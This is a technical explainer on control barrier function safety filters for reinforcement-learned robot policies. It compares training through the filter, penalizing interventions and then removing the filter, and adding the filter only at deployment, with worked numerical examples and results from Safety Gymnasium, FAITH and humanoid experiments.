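# Training robot policies with a control barrier function filter in the loop

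## How a barrier filter corrects a robot policy

A control barrier function filter is a program that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes against a mathematical description of where the robot may safely be. It passes acceptable actions through unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest acceptable one. Control engineers developed these filters for controllers they designed themselves, and have used them on cars, quadrotors and walking robots. Many robots now run controllers that were trained by trial and error. A learned controller adapts to whatever it encounters in training, so if the filter is running during training, the controller adapts to the filter too, and researchers disagree about whether that helps.

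The learning method is reinforcement learning. A *policy*, usually a neural network, receives measurements of the robot's state and outputs an *action*, such as a set of target angles for the joints, many times a second. After each action, a formula written by the designer computes a numerical *reward*, which adds a little for progress towards the goal and subtracts for a fall. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. For legged robots, the usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It collects a batch of runs with the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how much the policy can change before the next batch. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, list PPO and the older TRPO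 as the most frequent choice for legged locomotion. Because PPO needs very many trials, researchers commonly run them in simulation and then copy the trained network to the robot.

This procedure does not rule out any action. Deducting reward for collisions makes them rarer, but the policy has to collide before it can learn from the deduction, and there is no guarantee that it won't collide again after training. A safety filter instead corrects the action directly.

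### The safe set and the barrier condition

A barrier filter uses a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the state is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The states where h is zero or more make up the *safe set*. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. The aim is to make the safe set *forward invariant*, meaning that a robot that starts inside it never leaves.

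Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any point of the boundary. (The slope of h must not vanish there.) That theorem concerns the boundary alone, and a controller needs guidance earlier, before the robot arrives at full speed. Some later formulations required that h not decrease anywhere in the set, which is safe and far too strict: a robot 3 m from the wall could never move to 2 m. The modern *barrier condition* lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

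dh/dt ≥ −α h

The constant α is the *barrier gain*, in units of "per second". It sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary, and a larger gain lets it approach faster. If the condition holds at every moment, h never falls below the curve h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada used a similar comparison argument to prove invariance in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). They allow any increasing function of h that is zero at zero, and a constant multiple is the simplest case. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the condition requires h to rise. The filter therefore steers the robot back if a shove or a modelling error carries it across the boundary.

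A function h counts as a control barrier function only if the robot has, at every state, at least one action that satisfies the condition. The distance to an obstacle often fails this test. A robot that moves at 1.0 m/s towards a wall 0.20 m away, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s², needs 0.25 m to stop, so it will crash even though h is still positive. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, regard constructing a function that passes this test for a nonlinear robot with limited actuators as the main difficulty of the approach.

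### The smallest correction

Write u for the velocity that the policy proposes and v for the velocity that the robot executes. At each step the filter solves a quadratic program, that is, it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints:

minimize ‖v − u‖² subject to ∇h · v ≥ −α h

Here ∇h, the gradient, points in the direction in which h grows fastest, and ∇h · v is the rate at which h changes when the robot moves at velocity v. The constraint is therefore the barrier condition itself. With a single linear constraint and no limits on v, the program has an exact solution and needs no numerical solver:

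v = u, if ∇h · u ≥ −α h

v = u + (−α h − ∇h · u) ∇h / ‖∇h‖², otherwise

The bracket in the second line is the amount by which the proposed action misses the condition, and the filter adds just enough velocity along the gradient to make up the difference. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which trains humanoid policies with a filter and then removes it, uses this closed form for speed. It runs 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, and calling a solver for every robot at every step would slow training.

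Suppose a robot is 0.20 m from a wall. Its policy proposes moving at 1.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, and the barrier gain is 2 per second. Since h is 0.20 m, the barrier condition lets h fall at no more than 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 m/s. The proposed action would make h fall at 1.0 m/s, which is 0.6 m/s too fast. The gradient of h points straight away from the wall, so the filter subtracts 0.6 m/s from the approach speed and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The robot moves at 0.4 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it.

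At a gain of 1, the filter would allow an approach speed of only 0.2 m/s, and at a gain of 5 it would pass the whole proposal without an *intervention*, which is any step where the executed action differs from the proposed one. The gain also determines where interventions begin. For a policy that always proposes 1.0 m/s towards the wall, a filter with a gain of 2 starts intervening at a distance of 0.5 m. If the policy in the example keeps proposing the same action at that gain, the gap halves about every 0.35 seconds, shrinking from 0.2 m to 2.7 cm after one second, and the robot never reaches the wall.

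### Why the filter computes on a simpler robot

The example treats the robot as a point whose velocity the filter can set freely, which is not true of a humanoid. The Unitree G1, the robot that Yang and colleagues trained, has twelve leg joints. Each joint adds an angle and a speed to the state, for a total of 24 numbers, and the position, tilt and motion of the body add more. The forces also change with every footstep. According to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the grid-based numerical methods that compute the largest possible safe set work only up to about six state dimensions.

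Engineers therefore write h and the barrier condition for a *reduced-order model*, a simplified description that keeps only the quantities the hazard depends on. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as a way to extend barrier functions to higher dimensions, though they require extra design effort. The G1 work, for example, uses a different model for each task. For walking among obstacles, the model is a point moving in the plane, and h is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, minus the radius of each. For stairs, the model is the swing foot, and h is the horizontal distance from the foot to the next riser, so that the robot does not stub its toe. The Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into foot speed, relates the stair condition to the joints.

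Neither model includes balance. The barrier condition protects the modeled point or foot, but it protects the robot only to the extent that the legs produce the velocity the filter computed, and in practice they fail to do so often enough to matter.

### What time steps do to the guarantee

The barrier condition must hold at every instant, but simulators and robot computers act in steps of length Δt and hold the action constant during each step. The natural discrete-time version requires h after each step to be at least (1 − η) times h before it, for some η between 0 and 1. However, h at the next position is generally a nonlinear function of the action, so the filter loses its linear constraint and its closed-form solution. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses this discrete-time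 condition and avoids the difficulty by restricting h to linear functions of the state (plus a constant).

Yang and colleagues instead keep the continuous-time condition, apply it at each step, and bound the error. For a point that moves at the commanded velocity, they prove that after k steps

h(qₖ) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt)

where q is the position and αΔt plays the part of η. The first term is the exponential curve again, cut into steps. The second is the price of the steps. The filter treats h as a straight line during each step, and μ is the largest error this causes anywhere in the region where the robot moves. As the steps get shorter μ shrinks faster than Δt does, so the second term goes to zero.

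With a flat wall, h is linear and μ is zero. At steps of 0.005 seconds, the length used for the G1, the robot in the example is 2.68 cm from the wall after one second, against 2.71 cm in continuous time. With a curved wall, the second term is no longer zero. For a robot that circles at 1 m/s just inside a round wall of 1 m radius, with the same gain and step, it is a little over a millimetre, and it grows in proportion to the step. A designer can cover that with a small margin in h. The proof also requires αΔt to be no more than 1, because a longer step can carry the robot through the wall. In the example, a step of 0.6 seconds at 0.4 m/s moves the robot 0.24 m, and the wall is 0.20 m away.

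The bound covers only the sample times, and it assumes that the robot stays within a bounded region and that h is smooth. In the navigation task that Yang and his co-authors use to test their method, h is the smallest of the distances to several obstacles and walls, so it has a kink wherever two of them are tied for nearest. The task therefore doesn't strictly satisfy the smoothness assumption, though this is probably harmless at steps of a few milliseconds.

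### Projection, override and prediction

A barrier filter *projects* the proposed action onto the nearest one that satisfies the condition. Other safety filters *override* the proposed action. Wang and colleagues break a safety filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for when to intervene. An override filter runs the fallback whenever the monitor rejects the proposed action. If the fallback is to stop completely, the robot at the wall loses its 0.3 m/s of sideways motion along with its approach speed.

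The advantage of an override filter is that it can intervene later. If a robot can stop at will, the filter can let it approach at 1.0 m/s until the next step would take it through the wall. Oh and colleagues call a filter *perfect* if it changes only those actions that would take the robot out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe. The barrier filter in the example is too cautious by that standard, since it slows a robot that could still have stopped in time. Raising the gain enough removes this caution, but it also removes the gradual slowing that is the main attraction of a barrier filter over an abrupt switch. With steps of 0.005 seconds and a gain of 200 per second, for example, αΔt equals 1, and the filter lets the point robot cover all the remaining distance in a single step.

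Projection is also vulnerable to rounding errors. It puts the corrected action exactly on the border between safe and unsafe actions, so a small error can make the action unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues, in their survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), suggest aiming for a point some margin inside the safe region. In their benchmarks, replacing the unsafe action outright did better than projecting it.

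A *model predictive safety filter* simulates ahead instead of using a barrier function. In Kim and colleagues' version, called model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the proposed action for one control interval and then the fallback policy. It passes the action if the simulated robot stays safe and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. Otherwise it runs the fallback. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, 0.20 m from the wall, the filter runs every 0.02 seconds, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The simulated robot covers 0.02 m, then another 0.10 m while braking, and stops 0.08 m short of the wall, so the filter passes the full 1.0 m/s. If the brakes managed only 2 m/s², the filter would have stepped in about 0.27 m from the wall. Limited braking makes plain distance unsuitable as a barrier function, but this filter can handle it as long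 as the simulation includes it. However, the filter may interrupt a policy that was about to turn away by itself, because it checks only whether the fallback would still work after the action. Other versions solve an optimization problem over whole trajectories instead of simulating one fixed fallback.

### The first barrier filter in a training loop

Cheng and colleagues say their algorithm is the first to combine a barrier filter with model-free reinforcement learning. The filter itself used a deliberately poor model and a statistical estimate of that model's error, which improved as data came in. In a simulated pendulum task, the filter had to keep the angle within 1 radian of upright while its model overstated both mass and length by 40%. In a second task, the policy drove the fourth of five cars in a line, and the filter enforced a gap of 2 m. The team saw no violations during training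 in either task when the filter was on. Without it, the pendulum repeatedly left the safe region, and almost all the car trials had collisions, even late in learning.

They also noticed a problem that researchers have worked on ever since. If the policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers the car around it, the learning algorithm still updates the policy based on the proposed action, which the car never executed. To address this, they trained a second network to reproduce the sum of all the filter's earlier corrections and added its output to each new proposal. By the last round of pendulum training, the filter no longer had to correct anything, but the second network was by then doing part of the filter's work. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an ordinary policy would have learned to stay safe by itself. Both tasks were also much smaller than controlling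 a walking robot.

Researchers combine barrier filters with learned policies in three ways. Some train the policy with the filter active and keep the same filter on the deployed robot. Others train with the filter but deduct reward whenever it intervenes, so that the policy learns not to need the filter, which they can then remove. The rest train without a filter and add one only when they deploy the robot.

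## The case for training through the filter and keeping it

Oh and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, make the fullest argument for keeping the filter. They recommend building the safety filter first, running it on every action during training, rewarding the policy only for the task, and then deploying the policy and filter together. The policy gets no information about the filter and no penalty for triggering it. They argue that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce final performance, and that the common belief that safety filters impede learning is a misconception.

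One of the works they cite for that belief, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), points out that projecting a policy's actions onto the safe set does not, in general, give an optimal policy if training ignored the projection. The two positions are compatible because the warning is about policies trained without the filter, and the Princeton group trains with it from the start. They call their policy "filter-agnostic", but they mean only that its inputs and reward don't refer to the filter.

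### Moving the filter into the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever turns an action into a next state and a reward. The Princeton argument begins by counting the filter as part of it. Write u for the action that the policy proposes in state s, and φ(s, u) for the action that the robot executes after filtering. The *filtered environment* has these transition probabilities and rewards:

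P_φ(s′ | s, u) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, u))

r_φ(s, u) = r(s, φ(s, u))

Here P and r belong to the original environment, and s′ is the next state. The learner proposes u and observes the results of φ(s, u).

At least in theory, this also solves the problem Cheng and colleagues noticed, where the algorithm updates the policy on an action the car never executed. In the filtered environment, the proposed action is the right one to learn from, because the filter's correction is one of that action's consequences. Oh and colleagues therefore store the proposed action in the learner's memory, next to the reward from the executed action.

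Their argument needs the filter to be perfect. If we call an action safe when it cannot take the robot out of the largest safe set, a perfect filter meets two conditions at every state in that set:

- φ(s, u) is a safe action, whatever u is.
- φ(s, u) = u whenever u is already safe.

Suppose a point robot is 0.20 m from a wall, can stop instantly and chooses a new velocity every 0.1 seconds. A perfect filter allows any approach speed up to 2 m/s, because at that speed the robot just reaches the wall when it chooses its next velocity.

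### Why the best return survives

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays the same throughout training, that every run starts inside the largest safe set, that the environment's rules do not change, and that rewards are bounded. Three results follow. First, the robot never leaves the safe set, whatever policies the algorithm tries. Second, any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment. Third, if training ends within ε of the best return possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best return that any safe policy could earn.

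Safety follows from the definition of the filter. The existing convergence proofs apply unchanged because the filtered environment is an ordinary environment with fixed rules and bounded rewards. They still require their usual conditions, such as enough exploration.

Optimality takes a little more work. Let V(s) be the best expected return from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 per step. In the filtered environment, V satisfies

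V(s) = max over all u of { r(s, φ(s, u)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where the robot reaches s′ by executing φ(s, u). For a learner that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe u of { r(s, u) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The first maximum is over every action the filter can output. Every output is safe by the first condition, and the second condition means the policy can get any safe action through the filter by proposing it. The two maxima are therefore over the same actions, and the equations are identical. The equation has only one solution, because putting two different guesses for V into the right-hand side multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. So the best return in the filtered environment equals the best safe return.

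The proof holds whatever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one. Projecting to the nearest safe action and braking hard lead to the same optimum, because an optimal policy can always propose the best safe action itself. But a policy can also be optimal while relying on the filter. If the filter changes a proposed 5 m/s to the best speed, then proposing 5 m/s is also optimal. The theorem therefore applies only to the policy with the filter in place.

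### What a barrier filter gives up

A barrier filter violates the second condition because it also changes some safe actions. The proof still works if we replace the set of safe actions with the smaller set that satisfies the barrier condition, but the conclusion is weaker. Training through the filter can then find the best policy among those that satisfy the barrier condition, though a better safe policy may exist outside that group.

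How much performance this loses depends on the task. Suppose the point robot has to reach a spot 5 cm from the wall, moves at up to 1.0 m/s, and has a barrier filter with a gain of 2 per second. The filter starts to slow the robot 0.5 m from the wall. From there it takes 1.15 seconds to reach the spot, compared with 0.45 seconds under a perfect filter, and training cannot recover the difference. If the goal is a charging socket on the wall itself, the robot never reaches it. If the goal is in the middle of the room, the filter may not slow the robot at all.

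A barrier filter rejects some safe actions even when it is built on the largest safe set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) builds such a filter. Its barrier function is a learned safety value, the margin from failure that the robot can maintain against the worst disturbance. A perfect filter would allow any action that keeps this value at zero or above, but the barrier filter also requires the robot to keep a chosen share of the value at each step. With a share of 90%, it rejects an action that cuts the value from 0.10 to 0.05, even though that action is safe.

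The group had reason to accept the stricter barrier filter, because it worked better in simulation. The test used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions, while a second learned policy pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons to make it fall. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, in 38% with a learned approximation of the perfect filter, and in 100% with the barrier filter. A perfect filter intervenes only at the last safe moment, so a small error in the learned value is enough to make it intervene too late. The learned approximation also switched so often between the task controller and the fallback that the robot made little progress.

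The task controller in these trials was a simple path follower that had never trained through either filter, so the trials don't show whether training would have reduced the switching. They are evidence against the group's earlier advice to use the most permissive filter available, at least when that filter is a neural network with errors.

### An optimum the learner may not reach

The theorem locates the optimum but does not show that a learning algorithm will reach it. Existing convergence proofs cover algorithms such as Q-learning on a finite table of states and some actor-critic methods, in which a second network, the *critic*, estimates the return that will follow each state or action. These proofs do not guarantee that a large network trained with PPO will find the best policy.

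Filtering also causes what Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call *action aliasing*, where many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. With the barrier filter at 0.20 m and a gain of 2, proposals of 0.5, 1.0 and 5.0 m/s towards the wall all become 0.4 m/s and earn the same reward. A critic that has learned the returns correctly therefore assigns the same value to every proposal above 0.4 m/s. If the best speed is 0.1 m/s and the policy proposes 1.0 m/s, a slightly lower proposal would still become 0.4 m/s, so the gradient is zero and doesn't move the policy towards the better speed.

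One demonstration used a single fixed state of a quadrotor balancing task, with a critic trained for that state and 50 gradient steps to improve an action. Without a filter, the action moved to the optimum, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the proposed actions never entered the safe region, and projecting the last one onto it did not give the best safe action.

The demonstration used a deterministic policy, which makes the problem look worse than it often is. PPO adds random noise to its proposals, so some can land in the safe region by chance. If the policy in the example proposes 1.0 m/s on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, about 2% of its proposals fall below 0.4 m/s and provide a learning signal. At an average of 5 m/s, almost none do. Markgraf and colleagues also note that an inaccurate critic may help, since its errors can leave a slope where the true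 values are flat. Their theory doesn't cover PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a common alternative that reuses stored experience.

They agree with the Princeton group about the optimum, and prove that the best return is the same whether one treats a projection filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. But they add that this helps little in practice with continuous states and actions, where learners rarely find an optimal policy. The usual remedy is to deduct reward when the filter intervenes, which restores a gradient but also changes the policy's objective.

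### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot was a small car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed target inside a square wall without hitting any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

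Neither of their filters was a barrier filter. Both overrode the proposed action with a learned fallback policy, but they judged the proposal differently. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether the robot could still stay safe. The rollout-based filter, a form of model predictive shielding, simulated up to 100 steps in which the fallback had to bring the car nearly to a standstill. It has a safety guarantee because a stopped car is safe. However, it isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it rejects any action from which this fallback cannot stop the car, even if another fallback could.

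They trained the filtered policies with SAC and compared them with two baselines. One was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run so the policy could earn no further reward. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximizes return while keeping the expected number of violations within a set limit. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

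With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations in either task with any seed. With the value-based filter it committed some, though fewer than with either baseline. In the Goal task, the two filtered policies achieved nearly the same return. CPO's return was far lower at the common training budget and caught up only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster and achieved a clearly higher return than the one with the value-based filter or plain SAC. CPO achieved almost no return within the budget and never caught up with the rollout-based filter. The group reports the returns as learning curves, without a table of final values.

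A filter can only remove options, so it cannot raise the best possible return. The advantage in the Circle task must therefore come from the learning process. The group suggests that an unfiltered car often hits the wall when it tries to circle quickly, and that with the filter, those steps go to useful driving instead. The filter made less difference in the Goal task, where the car often has a clear path to the target.

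The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. It excludes any violations during the 2 million simulator steps used earlier to train the fallback and its value network, which is 13 to 20 times the task budget. For the value-based filter, the researchers also tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same robot and hazards, but someone training on a physical robot from the first step would still need a source for the filter.

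The experiment did not test adding a filter to the SAC policy that was trained without one. The results therefore show that training through a filter can work well, but not that it works better than adding the same filter after training.

### FAITH: learning the filter along with the policy

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and Amazon, includes a version of that comparison. Its method follows the Princeton one but needs neither a ready-made filter nor a model of the robot. It trains four networks together.

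The *safety critic* Q(s, u) predicts the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action u now and then acts as safely as it can. Harm H(s) is positive where the state is unsafe, the opposite sign to a barrier function, and for a deterministic robot the ideal critic satisfies

Q(s, u) = max{ H(s), min over u′ of Q(s′, u′) }

A *backup actor* learns to output the action with the lowest predicted harm, which supplies the minimum in this equation. The filter is a third network. It takes the state and the proposed action u, and outputs an executed action v that makes the following sum small:

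‖v − u‖² + λ · max{0, Q(s, v) + δ}

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalizes predicted harm beyond a safety margin δ. The weight λ rises during training until the safety term dominates. The fourth network, the task policy, is trained with PPO on runs with the filter switched on, using only the task reward.

The filter computes its correction in a single pass, so it is fast enough for a robot with many joints. An alternative that sampled 1,025 candidate actions and picked the closest acceptable one was 18 times slower, and it was also less safe in one of the two tasks where the team tried it.

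Minimizing the sum also gives an answer when no safe action is left, whereas an ordinary projection has no solution. Suppose an object at position 0.9 moves outward at speed 1, must stay below 1, and can brake at no more than 1. It will stop at 1.4 even under full braking. With a large λ, the ideal filter chooses an action whose predicted harm is close to the minimum. The excess is at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions, because changing the action can reduce the first term by at most D².

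Zhang and colleagues apply the Princeton theorem to a perfect version of their filter and acknowledge that its guarantee does not cover the learned one. The learned filter also keeps changing during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed filter. The task policy no longer has to trade safety against reward, but the filter's own training still depends on a weight, λ. In the simplest task, cutting the final λ to a quarter of its value reduced the safety rate from 100% to 0.01%, while doubling it did almost no harm.

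In their most informative experiment, they switched off only the training through the filter, so that PPO did not adapt to the corrections. They used two tasks. The first, Car-Circle, is a Safety Gym task much like the Circle task above. In the second, the double integrator, an object on a line must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward pulls it towards −2 or 2. The table gives means over training runs, with standard deviations for the returns.

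| Training | Car-Circle return | Car-Circle safety | Double-integrator return | Double-integrator safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.20 ± 0.71 | 100% | −220.64 ± 0.23 | 100% |
| Policy retrained through the finished filter | 18.46 ± 1.39 | 100% | −221.09 ± 0.22 | 99.98% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | 8.96 ± 5.21 | 98.44% | −230.45 ± 1.71 | 97.52% |

Without training through the filter, the Car-Circle return fell by more than half. On the double integrator, where the best possible controller gets a return of −219.37, the shortfall from that optimum grew from about 1.3 to about 11. The size of the Car-Circle effect is uncertain because there were so few training runs and the spread in the last row is so wide, but there is little doubt that training through the filter improved the return.

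Safety fell as well. The team thinks this is probably because a policy that never adapts keeps proposing unsafe actions, which fill the stored data and make a good filter harder to learn. If so, the last row had both a worse filter and a policy that had not adapted to it, and the worse filter may explain some of the lost return. The second row shows that a new policy can learn through a finished filter almost as well as in the full method. The comparison does not include a policy trained without any filter and then paired with that same finished one.

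FAITH's filter is not a barrier filter either, but in the double-integrator runs the team also trained PPO through an exact barrier function for the task. That policy scored −219.40 with no violations, 0.03 short of the best possible score. So slowing down inside the safe set does not always reduce the reward much. The reward here favours staying at the boundary, and an object that spends most of its time there loses little by arriving late. Barriers computed on a simplified model that ignored the acceleration limit did much worse.

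### A humanoid that falls away from people

The team also trained a simulated Unitree G1, with 29 joints and a 64-beam scan of its surroundings. The robot had to keep all 31 body parts out of marked regions that stood for people. Falling over did not count as unsafe. In Walking-Avoid the robot followed velocity commands, and in Push-Avoid it was also shoved at the start.

The baselines ran a walking policy, trained with PPO and no safety term, either alone or with a reduced-order barrier filter on its velocity commands. Each figure comes from 4,096 simulated runs. The last column shows how far the robot entered a marked region at its deepest point, averaged over the runs in which every controller failed.

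| Controller | Walking-Avoid safety | Walking-Avoid return | Push-Avoid safety | Push-Avoid return | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
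| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH was as safe as the safest barrier filters and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Its lead over the best-tuned baseline, a barrier filter with a gain of 1, was small. That baseline earned practically the same return and failed in about 12 of 4,096 runs, compared with about 2 for FAITH.

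In Push-Avoid, FAITH was the safest controller by just under one percentage point, but its return was about 30% lower than that of the barrier filters. The robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the marked region when the push was too strong. Training included no reward for falling away, although it did penalize contact forces, most heavily on the head and hands. Whether the added safety justifies the lower return depends on what the robot might land on, and the measure of harm does not account for how badly a person would be hurt.

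These tables cannot show how much training through the filter contributed, because the two methods also use different filters. FAITH's filter corrects all the joint targets using a critic that covers the whole body, while the barrier filter treats the robot as a disc and corrects only the planar velocity command. Only FAITH's policy trained through its filter. Either difference could account for the results. The team ran an ablation that separates them, but not on the humanoid.

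They also ran the controller on a physical G1, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push, the robot kept its balance and stayed clear of the boxes. After a hard push, it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. The team reports no success rate for these demonstrations and no measurement of how sensor noise or delays affected the filter.

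## The case for penalizing interventions and then removing the filter

Yang and colleagues at Caltech also train through a barrier filter, but they use it only in simulation. They penalize the filter's interventions during training and then run the policy on the robot without the filter. They describe the policy as having *internalized* the safety constraint.

### Why leave the filter behind

The team's first reason for removing the filter is to save computation. Many safety filters solve an optimization problem at every control step, and a humanoid has little computing power to spare. This argument is stronger for filters that simulate ahead or solve for the whole body than for the team's own filter, whose closed form takes a handful of multiplications.

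The second reason Yang and colleagues give is that a policy can learn to map noisy measurements to safe actions. A filter computes h from an estimate of where the robot and the obstacles are, and it treats that estimate as exact. If a wall is 0.20 m away but the camera estimate is 0.30 m, a filter with a gain of 2 per second allows an approach speed of 0.6 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. Their humanoid policy also receives a history of five observations, so it can average out some of the noise. But a designer could also give the filter a smoothed estimate and a wider margin, so the argument is weaker against a filter designed to handle noise.

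The stair-climbing task gives a stronger reason, though the team doesn't dwell on it. In that task, h is the distance from the swing foot to the next riser, and the G1 climbed with no camera or other sensor to measure it. The same filter could not have run on the robot, but the simulator has the exact position of every stair, so a filter that runs only in training can use information the robot will never have.

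The team also objects that filtering restricts exploration so much that a humanoid may never discover efficient movements. But their own method filters every action during training, so its exploration is restricted in the same way.

Without the filter, the robot loses the safety guarantee, because nothing checks the network's output before the motors carry it out. *HULK* (2026), a humanoid method that reuses the filter and the penalty and then removes both, acknowledges that the deployed policy does not inherit the guarantee.

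### The training loop

At each simulated step, the policy proposes a velocity u, and the training program computes the *barrier residual*

c = ∇h · u + α h

which is the barrier condition with everything moved to one side. The simulator executes u if c is zero or more, and the filter's correction v otherwise. The policy then earns the usual task reward for the state it reaches, plus a barrier term:

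w · [ min(c, 0) + exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²) − 1 ]

PPO updates the policy on the total reward. Both parts of the barrier term are zero when the filter passes the proposal and negative when it intervenes, so w weights a penalty on interventions. The constant σ sets how large a correction must be before the second part levels off.

The barrier term is by far the largest safety signal in the team's navigation task, where w is 100 and σ is 0.5. When the robot 0.20 m from a wall proposes to approach at 1.0 m/s and the barrier condition allows 0.4, the residual is −0.6 and the correction is 0.6 m/s. The two parts of the term are then −0.60 and −0.76, and the policy loses 136 points. It loses about 14 for proposing 0.5 m/s. A step towards the goal at top speed adds 20 points, and a collision subtracts 1, though a crash presumably also ends the run and forfeits all later reward.

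The two parts affect the policy at different distances from the limit. The first has the same slope everywhere, so it pushes an unsafe proposal back towards the limit with equal force whether the excess is 0.01 m/s or 5 m/s. The second is almost flat close to the limit, steepest at a correction of about 0.35 m/s, and flat again for large corrections, where it approaches −1. Yang and colleagues value the second part because this bound keeps it from overwhelming the task reward, but the first part is unbounded, so the sum is too. They did not train a policy with only one of the two parts, so it's unclear whether the second is needed.

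The parts also have different units, with the residual in units of h per second and the correction in units of the action. When h is a distance in metres and the action is a velocity, the two have the same size. Measuring h in centimetres would make the residual 100 times larger without changing the correction, so the same w would give a different penalty. On the stairs, where the residual is a foot speed and the action is a set of joint speeds, the balance between the parts also depends on the pose of the leg.

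### What each form of penalty rewards

Yang and colleagues sort the penalties in earlier work by their form. Some deduct a fixed amount at every intervention, some deduct more for a larger correction, and some build the reward from the barrier function. A one-step model shows how the form matters and why it matters less when the filter is running.

Let the robot again be 0.20 m from the wall with a limit of 0.4 m/s. It chooses an approach speed x of up to 1.0 m/s, and the task reward equals the speed it executes. The penalty is w times the square of the excess, x − 0.4. Without a filter, the robot executes whatever it proposes, and for any x above the limit its reward is

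R(x) = x − w (x − 0.4)²

The slope, 1 − 2w(x − 0.4), is zero at

x = 0.4 + 1/(2w)

so the best proposal is 0.9 m/s at w = 1 and 0.45 m/s at w = 10. A heavier penalty shrinks the excess but never removes it, because right at the limit the penalty has no slope and the task reward does.

Even a small excess over the speed limit can cause a collision. The limit falls as the robot approaches the wall, but the excess stays the same, so a robot that maximizes this reward at each step reaches the wall at a speed of 1/(2w). At w = 10, it hits the wall after 1.1 seconds at 0.05 m/s. A collision penalty, rather than the intervention penalty, would give a policy that looks further ahead a reason to stop in time.

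With the filter on, the robot executes 0.4 m/s whatever it proposes above the limit, and the reward becomes

R(x) = 0.4 − w (x − 0.4)²

This falls once x exceeds 0.4, so the best proposal is exactly 0.4 m/s for any positive w. At w = 0, all proposals of 0.4 m/s or more tie. The filter removes the gain from an unsafe proposal, and the penalty breaks the resulting tie. The table gives the best proposal for other penalties in the same model.

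| Deduction for an excess e | Best proposal without the filter | Best proposal with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m/s | anything from 0.4 m/s up |
| Constant, w | 0.4 m/s if w > 0.6, otherwise 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Linear, w·e | 0.4 m/s if w > 1, otherwise 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Squared, w·e² | 0.4 + 1/(2w), up to 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

The linear row covers both a penalty proportional to the correction and the barrier residual, which are equal in this example. Without the filter, a linear penalty can hold the policy exactly at the limit, but only if w exceeds the task reward per unit of speed. In a real task that rate varies from place to place, so the designer has to find a weight that exceeds it everywhere. With the filter, any positive weight gives the same optimum.

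With the filter on, a constant penalty deducts as much for a proposed speed of 0.5 m/s as for one of 1.0 m/s. It therefore leaves the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described largely in place, a drawback the table doesn't show. A penalty that grows with the excess speed has a slope everywhere above the limit.

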